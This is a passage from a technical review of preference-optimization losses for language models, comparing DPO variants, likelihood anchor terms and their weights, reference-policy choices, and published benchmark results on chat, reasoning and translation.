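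Two other comparisons suggest that the forward KL term contributes little to quality. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation without the term scored best of all the methods. On Anthropic's Helpfulness data, distillation with the term and several reward models won 65.8% of comparisons against the fine-tuned starting model, compared with 65.6% for distillation without either and 64.2% for DPO.

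Fisch and colleagues also mention that, in early experiments, the KL term worked slightly better with samples from the reference policy as its target than with the responses in the preference pairs, but they give no numbers. They evaluated summarization and helpfulness, so their results do not show whether this anchor protects unrelated abilities, which is the best reason for using it.

*Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) adds the same kind of term when training policies that choose actions, also to keep them from straying outside their data. Those policies do not generate text, so the results are little evidence of what weight to use for a language model or how much the term would help.

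Other methods use generated responses but do not anchor on the starting model. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) treats the model's answers with extra context as the chosen responses and its answers without that context as the rejected ones. It also uses the model with extra context as the reference policy, so training pulls toward a better policy than the starting model. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) does the reverse of anchoring by adding a penalty that lowers the likelihood of a generated response, with a gate that depends on the current gap between the chosen and rejected responses.

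### DPO-Positive: the starting model as a floor

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the starting model's probability for the chosen response as a floor. With u = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for each response, the loss as Cho and colleagues state it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(u_c-u_r-\kappa\max(0,-u_c)\big)$$

The penalty strength κ, written λ in the source paper, is not an anchor weight. The penalty is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference policy. Below that level, it grows in proportion to the fall in log-probability.

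Pairs that differ by only a few edits need such a floor most. Fisch and colleagues show why with a bag-of-words model, which gives each token a score and ignores word order. DPO raises the scores of tokens that are more frequent in the chosen response, lowers those of tokens that are more frequent in the rejected one, and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens with equal starting scores, and two four-token responses differ only in the last token. When the scores of the two differing tokens have moved by 5 in opposite directions, the chosen response's log-probability has fallen from −9.2 to −15.2, after a small initial rise. A response that repeats the favoured token four times has a probability of 81%. If the two responses share no tokens, the same change in scores raises the chosen response's log-probability to −5.6. Pairs of mathematics solutions that differ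 by a single wrong step are close to the first case.

The table compares the penalty with an NLL term on pairs with a margin of 4 at β = 0.1, where plain DPO has nearly stopped learning. It shows the push on the chosen response's log-probability, using η = 0.05 (λ = 0.005 on the summed scale) for the NLL term and κ = 5 as an illustrative value for the penalty.

| Change since the start, in nats | DPO | DPO plus NLL | DPO-Positive |
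|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen down 10, rejected down 50 | 0.0018 | 0.0068 | 0.44 |
| Chosen up 10, rejected down 30 | 0.0018 | 0.0068 | 0.0018 |

DPO-Positive pushes the chosen response up about 240 times as hard as DPO when that response has lost probability, and is identical to DPO when it has gained probability. The NLL term gives the same small push in both rows because it does not fade as the margin grows, which *3D-Properties* (2024) also shows.

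A likelihood term that keeps raising the probability of the chosen responses throughout training is useful if those responses are better than what the model writes. If they are worse, the model keeps learning from them after it has fitted the preference, which is one reason some losses anchor weak chosen responses differently. The one-sided penalty avoids this because it applies only when a chosen response's probability falls below its probability under the starting model.

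But the penalty has two weaknesses. The first is that it sits inside the sigmoid, so switching it on also strengthens the downward push on the rejected response, from 0.0018 to 0.073 in the first row of the table. Cho and colleagues find that rejected responses heavily influence DPO-Positive, as they do DPO, which can raise the probability of responses unlike any in the data. The second weakness is that the penalty can be off at a harmful solution. In the three-response example, the harmful solution gives the chosen response a probability of 0.50, above its starting value of 0.45, so DPO-Positive allows this solution just as DPO does.

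The floor can also be too high. *From r to Q* shows that if the model was first fine-tuned on the chosen responses, their likelihood should fall on average during DPO. The penalty is therefore active on many pairs from early in training and resists some of the movement that DPO needs. Removing that resistance is not clearly safe either, because the same paper warns that in this case DPO lowers the likelihood of all the training data in favour of extrapolated responses.

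### The policy behind the chosen responses as the reference

A floor or a forward KL term assumes that the starting model is worth staying close to. Jang and colleagues start from the opposite worry, that a weak reference policy holds the trained model back. Their method, Implicit policy Regularized Preference Optimization, replaces the reference with the unknown policy π_w that produced the chosen responses. It also penalizes responses that the policy behind the rejected ones, π_l, would produce:

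$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\pi_l(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w)$$

The optimum is proportional to (π_w/π_l)·exp(r/β). Solving for r and inserting it into the Bradley-Terry formula, as in DPO, gives a loss in which π_w and π_l appear only as a ratio. Nobody can compute either probability, but a classifier can estimate the ratio. Jang and colleagues train a discriminator d to tell chosen from rejected responses, and for an ideal discriminator d/(1 − d) equals π_w/π_l. The loss becomes

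$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi(y_r)}-\log\frac{d(y_c)}{1-d(y_c)}+\log\frac{d(y_r)}{1-d(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

If the discriminator gives the chosen response 0.8 and the rejected one 0.3, the last two terms together subtract 2.23 from the log-probability gap. The discriminator thus sets a target gap for each pair, which replaces the reference policy's gap that DPO subtracts.

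The method anchors the model less than its name suggests. The derivation contains a KL penalty toward the policy behind the chosen responses, but the final loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities. The loss can therefore fall while both responses become less likely, which an NLL term on the chosen responses would resist. The supporting theory also relies on the strong assumption that the reference policy never gives a better response more probability than a worse one. This fails for an incoherent string, which is both worse and less likely than a decent answer.

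Jang and colleagues compared the method with DPO in four settings, using UltraFeedback or preference sets built from it. They also tried a version that divides log-probabilities by response length. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 against GPT-4 Turbo, with the average answer length in brackets.

| Starting model | DPO | Implicit policy | Implicit policy, length-normalized |
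|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first dataset | 39.0% (1,921) | 40.0% (2,240) | 41.3% (1,721) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, second dataset | 46.6% (2,000) | 48.3% (2,187) | 52.3% (1,720) |
| Mistral-7B base, after SFT | 15.1% (1,712) | 12.9% (3,297) | 17.8% (1,635) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 25.4% (1,721) | 28.1% (3,476) | 28.0% (2,332) |

The headline gain of up to 15.4 points is in raw win rate on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the answers were twice as long as DPO's. With length control, the gain on that model is 2.7 points. The basic version differs from DPO by −2.2 to +2.7 points, which is within two standard errors if the errors reported for the raw win rates also apply to the length-controlled ones.

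The length-normalized version beats DPO in all four settings, but much of that gain may come from the normalization. SimPO, which also normalizes by length but has no reference policy, scored higher than this version in three of the four settings, though only after a search over 18 combinations of two parameters. Jang and colleagues searched three values of β for their method, which took 11 hours in total, compared with 27 for SimPO and 6 for DPO.

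Results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, were also mixed. On the first Llama dataset, both versions scored below DPO when the benchmark controlled for style, at 29.1% and 27.6% against 31.7%. The new reference did not preserve other abilities. On GSM8K, the two versions reached 54.6% and 56.4%, slightly better than DPO's 51.2% but more than 20 points below the starting model. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this loss as a limitation.

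### Trust-Region DPO: a reference that moves

Another answer to a weak starting model is to update the reference policy toward the model being trained. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) describes two ways to do this. The soft update mixes a fraction α of the current model's parameters into the reference after every training step. The hard update copies the current model into the reference every τ steps.

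Their reasoning is that the gradient and curvature of the DPO loss both shrink as the margin grows, so a model that has begun to make both responses less likely may have difficulty recovering. Replacing the reference with the current model resets the margin to zero and restores the gradient with respect to the margin to its starting strength. For example, at β = 0.05, a log-probability gap that has widened by 100 nats gives a margin of 5, and this gradient has fallen to 1.3% of its starting strength. With a hard update after every 20 nats, the margin never exceeds 1 and the gradient stays above 53%.

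This is the opposite of anchoring on the starting model's samples. After several updates, the loss no longer ties the model directly to the starting model. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that moving away from the starting model is harmless if quality improves.

On Llama-3-8B, after supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat and preference training on UltraFeedback, the updates raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 18.2% to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. On Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 15.9% to 21.3% with soft updates and 20.2% with hard updates. These gains are larger than those Jang and colleagues report over DPO for their basic method, although the two papers used different starting models.

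The speed of the reference updates matters. Gorbatovski and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare 500 Reddit summaries from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained this way with summaries from plain DPO. With a hard update every 512 steps, the model won 47.4% of comparisons and lost 42.0%. They call this result statistically significant, but excluding ties, the lead is about 1.3 standard errors. The model won 30.4% and lost 59.6% with a hard update every 64 steps, and won 19.0% and lost 75.4% with a soft update of α = 0.8. At α = 0.8, the reference trails the model by a quarter of a step on average, so it can hardly restrain the model.

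## How large the weight should be: sweeps on chat data

Most chat recipes keep the reference policy fixed and anchor on the chosen responses, so the main setting left to tune is the anchor weight λ. Few papers publish a search over λ. Yuan and colleagues published one, which they ran to get a fair baseline for their own method.

### The sweep on Llama-3-8B

Yuan and colleagues trained a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for one epoch on the roughly 61,000 pairs of UltraFeedback. They added an NLL term on the chosen response with λ at 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.03 did best on AlpacaEval 2.0. In the table, agreement is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability. The last row is their own method, which sets the reference policy's log-probability gap to zero whenever that policy gives the rejected response the higher probability.

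| Loss | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO plus NLL, λ = 0.03 | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| DPO with the clipped reference gap | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The gain of 1.8 points is small and probably inflated, because they picked the best of five weights on the same benchmark that they report. A win rate near 24% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If five equally good runs differed by chance with that standard deviation, the best would beat their average by about 1.7 points. The chance differences may be smaller, since all the runs answer the same prompts, but the sweep is still weak evidence that the term improves chat quality. The paper also gives no scores for the other four weights, so a λ of 0.5 may have been nearly as good as 0.03, or worse than plain DPO.

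### Equal losses and equal gradients

Yuan and colleagues stopped at λ = 0.5 because, at that weight, the weighted NLL term about equaled the DPO loss at the start of training. They reason that the NLL term should regularize training without dominating it.

This remark also shows that their code must divide the NLL by response length, although their formula uses the summed log-probability. At the start, the model equals the reference policy, so m = 0 and the DPO loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 on every pair. If 0.5 times the NLL equals 0.693, the NLL is about 1.4 nats. That is plausible as a per-token average but far too low for a whole response, which would come to over 400 nats at 300 tokens.

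But the value of a loss is a poor guide to its influence, because training follows the gradient. With a 300-token response and β = 0.01, the NLL term at λ = 0.5 pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with strength 0.5/300 ≈ 0.0017, only a third of DPO's β/2 = 0.005, even though the two losses are equal. The pushes would match at λ = 1.5. At β = 0.1 they would match at λ = 15, but the losses would still be equal at λ = 0.5, because the starting value of the DPO loss does not depend on β. The rule therefore gives the same limit for recipes in which the supervised term has very different strengths relative to DPO.

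A more useful measure is η, the ratio of λ to β when both losses use summed log-probabilities. When only the NLL term is averaged over n tokens, η = λ/(nβ). The paper states β = 0.01 for a DPO run with the same 55.9% agreement as the sweep's baseline, so the sweep very likely used that value too. The figures below are not in the paper and assume β = 0.01 and 300 tokens per response.

| λ in the sweep | η | NLL share of the push on the chosen response, at the start | NLL share at m = 1 |
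|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.7% | 1% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 6% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 17% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 25% | 38% |

The best weight corresponds to η ≈ 0.01, close to the 0.005 that Liu and colleagues used for Regularized Preference Optimization. The two searches were independent and used different models and selection criteria, so the agreement is somewhat reassuring. It would mean less if the win rate barely depends on the weight in this range. If β had been 0.1, the other value in the paper's grid, η would be 0.001 and the two weights would no longer be close.

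### Other published weights and library settings

The same conversion makes other recipes comparable. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (Adler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest, in which NVIDIA added the likelihood term because longer DPO training improved some metrics but harmed others. The report gives only the ranges NVIDIA searched, which were 0.00001 to 0.001 for the supervised weight and 0.0003 to 0.003 for β. A β that small only makes sense if the log-probabilities are summed, because averaging them would leave the margin close to zero.

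| Recipe | Reported weight | β | NLL term | η at 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, beta series | 0.00005 | 0.01 | Summed | 0.005 |
| Liu and colleagues, mathematics and coding | 0.2 | 0.5 | Averaged | 0.001 |
| Yuan and colleagues, best of five | 0.03 | 0.01 | Averaged | 0.01 |
| Pang and colleagues, reasoning | 1 | 0.1 | Averaged | 0.033 |
| Nemotron-4, range searched | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.0003 to 0.003 | Summed | 0.003 to 3.3 |

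The reported weights differ by a factor of 100,000. Excluding the Nemotron-4 range, whose final setting is not public, the η values differ by a factor of 25. Response length also affects η. Mathematics solutions are often shorter than chat answers, and at 200 tokens the η value for Pang and colleagues is 0.05.

Software settings can hide these differences. TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training, added an option for the term called `rpo_alpha`, named after Pang and colleagues' method. It averages the NLL over tokens and has a recommended value of 1, which fits β = 0.1. If a user lowers β to 0.01 and leaves the option at 1, η rises from 0.033 to 0.33, and the NLL term then supplies 40% of the initial push on the chosen response.

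NVIDIA's newer library has separate settings for the KL coefficient, the preference loss weight and the supervised loss weight. NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* also describes a separate switch for each loss that averages its log-probabilities. The documentation's example command sets the supervised weight to 0.1 and turns on averaging for the preference loss. The table shows what a weight of 0.1 means under each combination of the switches, with an illustrative β of 0.05, a preference weight of 1 and 300 tokens.

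| Preference loss | Supervised loss | Formula for η | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | Summed | λ/β | 2 |
| Summed | Averaged | λ/(nβ) | 0.007 |
| Averaged | Averaged | λ/β | 2 |
| Averaged | Summed | nλ/β | 600 |

With the same two numbers, the likelihood term can therefore be negligible or overwhelm the preference loss. Averaging the preference loss also calls for a larger β. Yuan and colleagues searched β values of 2 and 10 for length-normalized methods, and 0.01 and 0.1 for the others. With both losses averaged and β = 2, a supervised weight of 0.1 gives η = 0.05.

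### What happens when the preference gradient fades

The DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so a likelihood term with a fixed weight gains relative influence during training, even if the weight is well chosen. Cho and colleagues conclude that if λ is large enough to fix DPO's problem, the likelihood term will eventually dominate the updates and pull the model away from the reference policy.

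Their contour maps change shape with the weight, but for any positive weight the exact minimum is where the chosen response has probability 1 and the rejected one 0. The weight affects which moves toward that minimum lower the loss most. In the maps, the reference policy gives the chosen response 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, with β = 0.1. The model could move to 0.99 and 0.01, or it could leave the chosen response at 0.4 and cut the rejected one to 0.0001. Under plain DPO, the second option has the lower loss, 0.41 against 0.55. It is still lower with λ = 0.1, at 0.50 against 0.55. With λ = 1, the first option is much lower, at 0.56 against 1.32, and at λ = 10 the loss is nearly pure imitation.

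On such a map, λ = 1 corresponds to η = 10, a thousand times the best value in the Llama-3-8B sweep. The map lets the two probabilities vary independently and shows their full range up to 1. In a real run, one epoch at a low learning rate changes a response's log-probability by a small fraction of its total, and the updates on thousands of pairs add up.

Cho and colleagues also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, around 640 pairs, to see where each loss leads. DPO made both the chosen and rejected responses less likely. Adding the NLL term with λ = 1 drove the chosen responses toward a probability of 100% and the rejected ones toward 0%. The KL divergence from the reference policy was still 347, barely below plain DPO's 372, and the model produced a long string of meaningless fractions when asked to solve a simple equation. This run supports the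 argument about domination, but its settings were extreme. The learning rate was 50 to 100 times the values they used in their main experiments, and no practical recipe repeats each pair 100 times.

In the main experiments, DPO plus NLL did slightly better than DPO on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow the verifiable instructions in 541 prompts. The total score rose from 25.25 to 25.95 on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 72.73 to 73.53 on a 7-billion-parameter model. On the strictest measure, the share of prompts with every instruction satisfied, the larger model gained 1.3 points, or seven prompts. Each figure comes from one run, so these results are consistent with either no effect or a small benefit.

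Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, caps the reward for making the rejected response unlikely. It replaces π(y_r) in the DPO loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_r)=\mu\,\pi(y_r)+(1-\mu)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r)$$

The mixture cannot fall below (1 − μ)π_ref(y_r). With μ = 0.5, the value they recommend, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero widens the effective gap by only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so any further widening must come from raising the chosen response's probability. They prove that, for a single pair on which the loss never rises during training, the chosen response keeps at least half its starting probability.

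Bounded-DPO's gradients are very different from those of a loss with a small fixed λ. In the standard recipe with η = 0.01, the gradient on the chosen response's log-probability starts only 2% larger than the gradient on the rejected response's, whereas in Bounded-DPO it starts twice as large. The chosen gradient is still βσ(−m), with the mixture inside the margin, but the rejected gradient nearly vanishes once that response's log-probability has fallen by a few nats. After that, training resembles supervised learning on the chosen responses, with a weight that starts near β/2 and fades as they gain probability.

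Bounded-DPO had the highest IFEval scores at both model sizes, 27.15 and 74.28, but it led DPO plus NLL by only about a point on each. Its KL divergence in the 100-epoch run was 177. With a constant λ, the likelihood term dominates late in training. A likelihood push that fades avoids this, which is a sensible reason to prefer it for long runs.

### Benchmark scores and chat win rates can move in opposite directions

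*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* gives the clearest case of a supervised term protecting some abilities but lowering chat quality. It compares three models trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows each model's average score on seven tests of knowledge and common sense, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Measure | Starting model | DPO | DPO plus SFT term |
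|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Seven-test average | 64.9 | 62.1 | 68.8 |
| | Win rate | 18.2% | 23.7% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Seven-test average | 68.2 | 65.0 | 68.7 |
| | Win rate | 18.8% | 21.7% | 4.1% |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | Seven-test average | 61.5 | 59.9 | 56.6 |
| | Win rate | 4.5% | 9.0% | 2.7% |

On Mistral and Llama, the supervised term more than reversed the drop in test scores that DPO caused, but on OLMo it tripled the drop. The length-controlled win rate was lower than DPO's on all three models, and lower than the starting model's on Llama and OLMo. Mistral's raw win rate hardly changed (18.3%, against 18.1% for DPO), but Llama's fell from 24.2% to 4.1%.

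The paper does not state the weight of the supervised term, but another measurement suggests that it was high. After DPO, Llama ranked 74.7% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, meaning that training had raised the length-normalized log-probability of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one. With the added term it ranked only 37.7% correctly, which is worse than guessing, and Mistral fell from 80.7% to 53.2%. The models trained with the term had learned little or nothing from the comparisons, as one would expect if imitation of the chosen responses dominated. The term is too weak to have this effect at the weight Yuan and colleagues found best, so the two papers probably tested very different weights.

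The paper also reports two win rates on the older AlpacaEval for Llama with the supervised term. One table gives 93.52%, slightly above DPO, and the main table gives 76.43%. The lower figure fits the collapse on AlpacaEval 2 much better, so the apparent improvement on Llama is weak evidence that the term helps.

DPO does not always cause the benchmark losses that the supervised term is supposed to repair. Yuan and colleagues tested DPO on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It raised the average score on six tests by 1.7 to 3.1 points in three of these four settings and lowered it by 0.1 in the fourth. However, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 1.3 to 3.1 points in three of the four settings. A developer can therefore check whether DPO harmed the abilities that matter before adding a term to protect them.

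*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* proposes a regularizer that penalizes any change in the combined length-normalized probability of the two responses. Unlike an NLL term, it has no effect once that total is back at its starting value. Combined with a length-normalized DPO loss, it beat DPO on both the seven-test average and the length-controlled win rate for all three models, reaching 71.2 and 25.0% on Llama. Some of this gain comes from the length normalization. In a separate ablation on Llama, the normalized loss alone reached a win rate of 28.5%, and the regularizer added 0.9 points.

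### SimPO and ORPO: training without a reference policy

λ can't be compared with β in methods that have no KL penalty. One such method, SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), trains the length-normalized log-probability of the chosen response to exceed that of the rejected one by a fixed margin. In an ablation, Meng and colleagues found that adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, although it helped on GSM8K, which is the same conflict between chat preferences and mathematics. The win rate fell even though SimPO's loss doesn't refer to the starting model, which might make a supervised term seem more necessary than in DPO.

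The comparison of baselines by Yuan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. SLiC-HF, which has a likelihood term but no reference policy, had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO in all four settings, by 2.7 to 11 points. SimPO, which has neither a likelihood term nor a reference policy, beat DPO in all four, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. SLiC-HF and SimPO also differ in their ranking losses and in length normalization, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to the likelihood term alone. But SimPO's results show that a model can do well on this benchmark with no explicit anchor, at least when trained for a single epoch at a low learning rate.

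ORPO (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) takes the opposite approach. It fine-tunes the model and teaches it preferences in one stage, so the likelihood has weight 1 and the preference term has the adjustable weight w:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{n}\log\pi(y_c)-w\,\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c}-\log\frac{P_r}{1-P_r}\right)$$

P_c and P_r are the per-token probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, computed as the exponentials of their average log-probabilities. With an average NLL of 1.4 nats, P_c is about 0.25. If the two responses are equally likely at the start and w = 0.1, the default in TRL, the preference term pushes up the chosen response's average log-probability with strength 0.1 × 0.5/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.07. The likelihood term pushes it up with strength 1, which is 15 times as strong.

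Such a ratio would be too risky in a recipe that starts from a well-tuned chat model. It makes sense in ORPO because the model still has to learn to answer prompts, and it learns this only from the chosen responses. The advantage is less clear when the model has already been through SFT. Cho and colleagues applied ORPO after SFT and measured an IFEval score of 25.81, compared with 25.25 for DPO and 25.95 for DPO plus NLL.

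### Raising the KL coefficient instead

If the model drifts too far during training, a developer can raise β or add a likelihood term, but the two have different effects. Raising β makes the preference gradient fade sooner as the log-probability gap widens, but the loss still does not depend on which response's log-probability changed.

At β = 0.1, the DPO loss is 0.105 when the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens by 22 nats, whether the chosen response gained 11 and the rejected one lost 11, or the chosen response lost 20 and the rejected one lost 42. An NLL term makes the loss for the second outcome higher by 0.031 with η = 0.01 and by 0.31 with η = 0.1. The likelihood term therefore favors the first outcome, which changing β cannot do, but the smallest published weights are too small for it to compete with the rest of the loss.

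Raising β with λ fixed also lowers η. Most of these recipes use optimizers such as AdamW, which largely cancel the overall scale of the gradient, so the ratio between the two terms matters more than the size of either. A sweep over β should therefore hold η constant rather than λ, so that the effect of β isn't mixed with the effect of changing η.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, lowered β to see how DPO responds to more aggressive training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 preference pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. As β decreased, DPO's performance fell sharply, while the paper's own method continued to improve. That method leaves the chosen response alone and weakens the penalty on rejected-response tokens whose gradients resemble those of the chosen response.

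Under the published formula, each rejected token keeps between 27% and 73% of its usual penalty, and a token whose gradient is unrelated to the chosen response's keeps half. Like Bounded-DPO, the method therefore starts by pushing the chosen response up about twice as hard as it pushes the rejected one down on average, and the extra push on the chosen response shrinks with the preference gradient. This kind of reweighting removed the damage from a low β, which suggests that much of the damage came from pushing rejected responses down too hard and that β is a crude way to prevent it.

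A low β often looks better on chat preferences, which these 11 benchmarks do not measure. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* chose β for plain DPO by the win rate on the older AlpacaEval, and for all three models the best value was the lowest on the grid, 0.01 or 0.03. The same runs lowered the average score on the seven knowledge and common-sense tests by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Choosing β by chat win rate alone can therefore cause the drops in benchmark scores that a developer then tries to repair with a larger λ.

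## When the preferred responses are worse than the model

The right anchor weight also depends on how good the chosen responses are. A preference label ranks two responses against each other but does not show how either compares with what the model would write itself. An NLL term trains the model to reproduce the chosen response even when the model's own would be better. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, give the example of a dataset whose chosen responses tend to score 8 out of 10 and whose rejected ones score 6, while the model already writes answers that score 9. Copying the chosen responses would make this model worse, even though every label is correct. They estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, the dataset behind many published chat results.

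### Human references in machine translation

Developers usually train translation models to reproduce human-written reference translations. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) checked how good those references are. They used FLORES-200, a human-translated dataset, with 2,009 sentences per direction for five languages paired with English. GPT-4 and ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, translated the same sentences. Two automatic metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, then scored the human and machine translations without comparing them with a reference.

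For translation into English, the references averaged 85.3 on KIWI-XXL, against 88.3 for ALMA and 89.2 for GPT-4. ALMA's translation scored above the reference for 73% of sentences on KIWI-XXL and 60% on XCOMET. For translation from English, the references had the highest averages, but ALMA's translation still scored above the reference for 42% of sentences on KIWI-XXL and 35% on XCOMET. The size of the gap is uncertain because these metrics may give higher scores to machine-like text, and Xu and colleagues did not ask people to rate the references.

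They built the chosen set by competition. Each sentence had three translations (the reference, GPT-4's and ALMA's). The one with the highest average score became the chosen response, the one with the lowest became the rejected response, and they discarded the third. References make up only 17% to 27% of the resulting data, depending on the language, if the paper's breakdown counts the chosen translations. The loss is

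$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_c)-\beta\log\pi(y_r)\big)-\log\pi(y_c)$$

The first part is the DPO loss with β = 0.1 and a uniform distribution in place of the reference policy. The reference terms cancel, so training needs only one model in memory. The second part is an NLL term on the chosen translation, with weight λ = 1.

The printed formula sums both parts over tokens, which gives η = 10. The NLL term would then supply 95% of the gradient on the chosen translation when the two translations start out equally likely. If the code instead averages the NLL over tokens, a 30-token translation gives η = 0.33, and the NLL term's share falls to 40%. Averaging is more plausible, because if imitation had supplied 95% of the gradient, the model should have scored about the same as with supervised training, and it scored much higher.

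The table gives average scores on separate test sets from the WMT translation competitions. All the trained models start from ALMA and use the same pairs.

| | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 80.10 | 85.77 | 83.47 | 92.85 |
| Starting model | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| Supervised training on the chosen translations | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
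| DPO | 81.36 | 86.58 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| DPO plus NLL | 82.42 | 89.05 | 84.74 | 93.53 |
| Contrastive Preference Optimization | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

Adding the NLL term to DPO raised all four scores by 1.1 to 2.7 points. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that people agree 80% of the time with a 1.24-point difference on either rater, so most of these gains should be visible to a reader. For translation from English, neither supervised training nor DPO alone improved on the starting model, but combining them did.

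The rejected translations also mattered. When Xu and colleagues replaced them with copies of the chosen translation that had words deleted or swapped, the KIWI-XXL score for translation from English fell from 85.74 to 83.13, although the anchor was unchanged. Dropping ALMA's or GPT-4's translations from the candidates hurt performance too, each in a different direction of translation.

Since KIWI-XXL and XCOMET were used both to select the training data and to score the results, some of the gain could come from fitting these metrics rather than from translating better. The best check is human evaluation, in which four bilingual speakers rated 400 Chinese-to-English pairs and gave the new model an average of 5.16 out of 6, against 4.86 for ALMA. The new model was better on 37.5% of sentences, worse on 22.2%, and tied on the rest. In translation from English, its BLEU score, which measures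 overlap with the human references, fell from 31.9 to 27.0, as one would expect if it had learned to depart from them.

The experiments support using an NLL term on a filtered chosen set. Xu and colleagues did not test the same loss with the raw references, so the experiments don't show how much damage those would have done.

### Pairs in which both responses are weak

Filtering helps only if some candidate is better than the model's usual output. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) studied the case where no candidate is better. They removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained two Llama models on the rest. The first two columns are averages over eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

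| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The 8B model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 | 24.9% |
| Supervised training on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 | 8.9% |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 | 26.3% |

DPO's gain on the larger model is small, but supervised training on the same chosen responses cost it 7.8 points.

In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. Supervised training on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs whose chosen answer had three headings and whose rejected answer had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, DPO lowered the number to 1.1. Supervised training moves the model toward the chosen responses, while DPO extrapolates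 the difference between chosen and rejected responses.

The same pattern appeared in a full training recipe. Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averages 57.2 on eleven benchmarks, and used DPO to train it to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 1.5-billion one. The trained model averaged 63.4, compared with 63.0 when trained on the original Tülu 3 preference data, whose chosen responses came from much stronger models and were judged by GPT-4o. Even training it to prefer the 1.5-billion model's answers to those of a 0.5-billion one gave 59.3, although the 1.5-billion model itself averages only 45.8.

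Across 21 such datasets, supervised training improved the model only when the chosen responses came from a stronger model. DPO improved it with chosen responses of any quality, but the gains levelled off once those responses were about as good as the model's own. Geng and colleagues found two exceptions, in which the chosen responses came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter relatives. In both, DPO made the model worse, and the likelihood of both the chosen and rejected responses fell.

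Geng and colleagues did not test a combined loss, but DPO is that loss at λ = 0, and supervised training is its limit as λ becomes very large. Adding an NLL term on weak chosen responses should therefore move the result from the DPO row of the table toward the supervised one. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's chat win rate collapsed with a supervised term, which fits this prediction. The prediction reverses in the two exceptions because the chosen responses there were far better than the model's own and DPO was making them less likely.

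### Choosing the direction of the push

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose to pick the loss according to which side is better. Their method, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), has one variant for chosen responses that beat the model and another for chosen responses that do not. The first, APO-zero, which Vu and colleagues used on expert speech, pushes the chosen response up. The second, APO-down, has the loss

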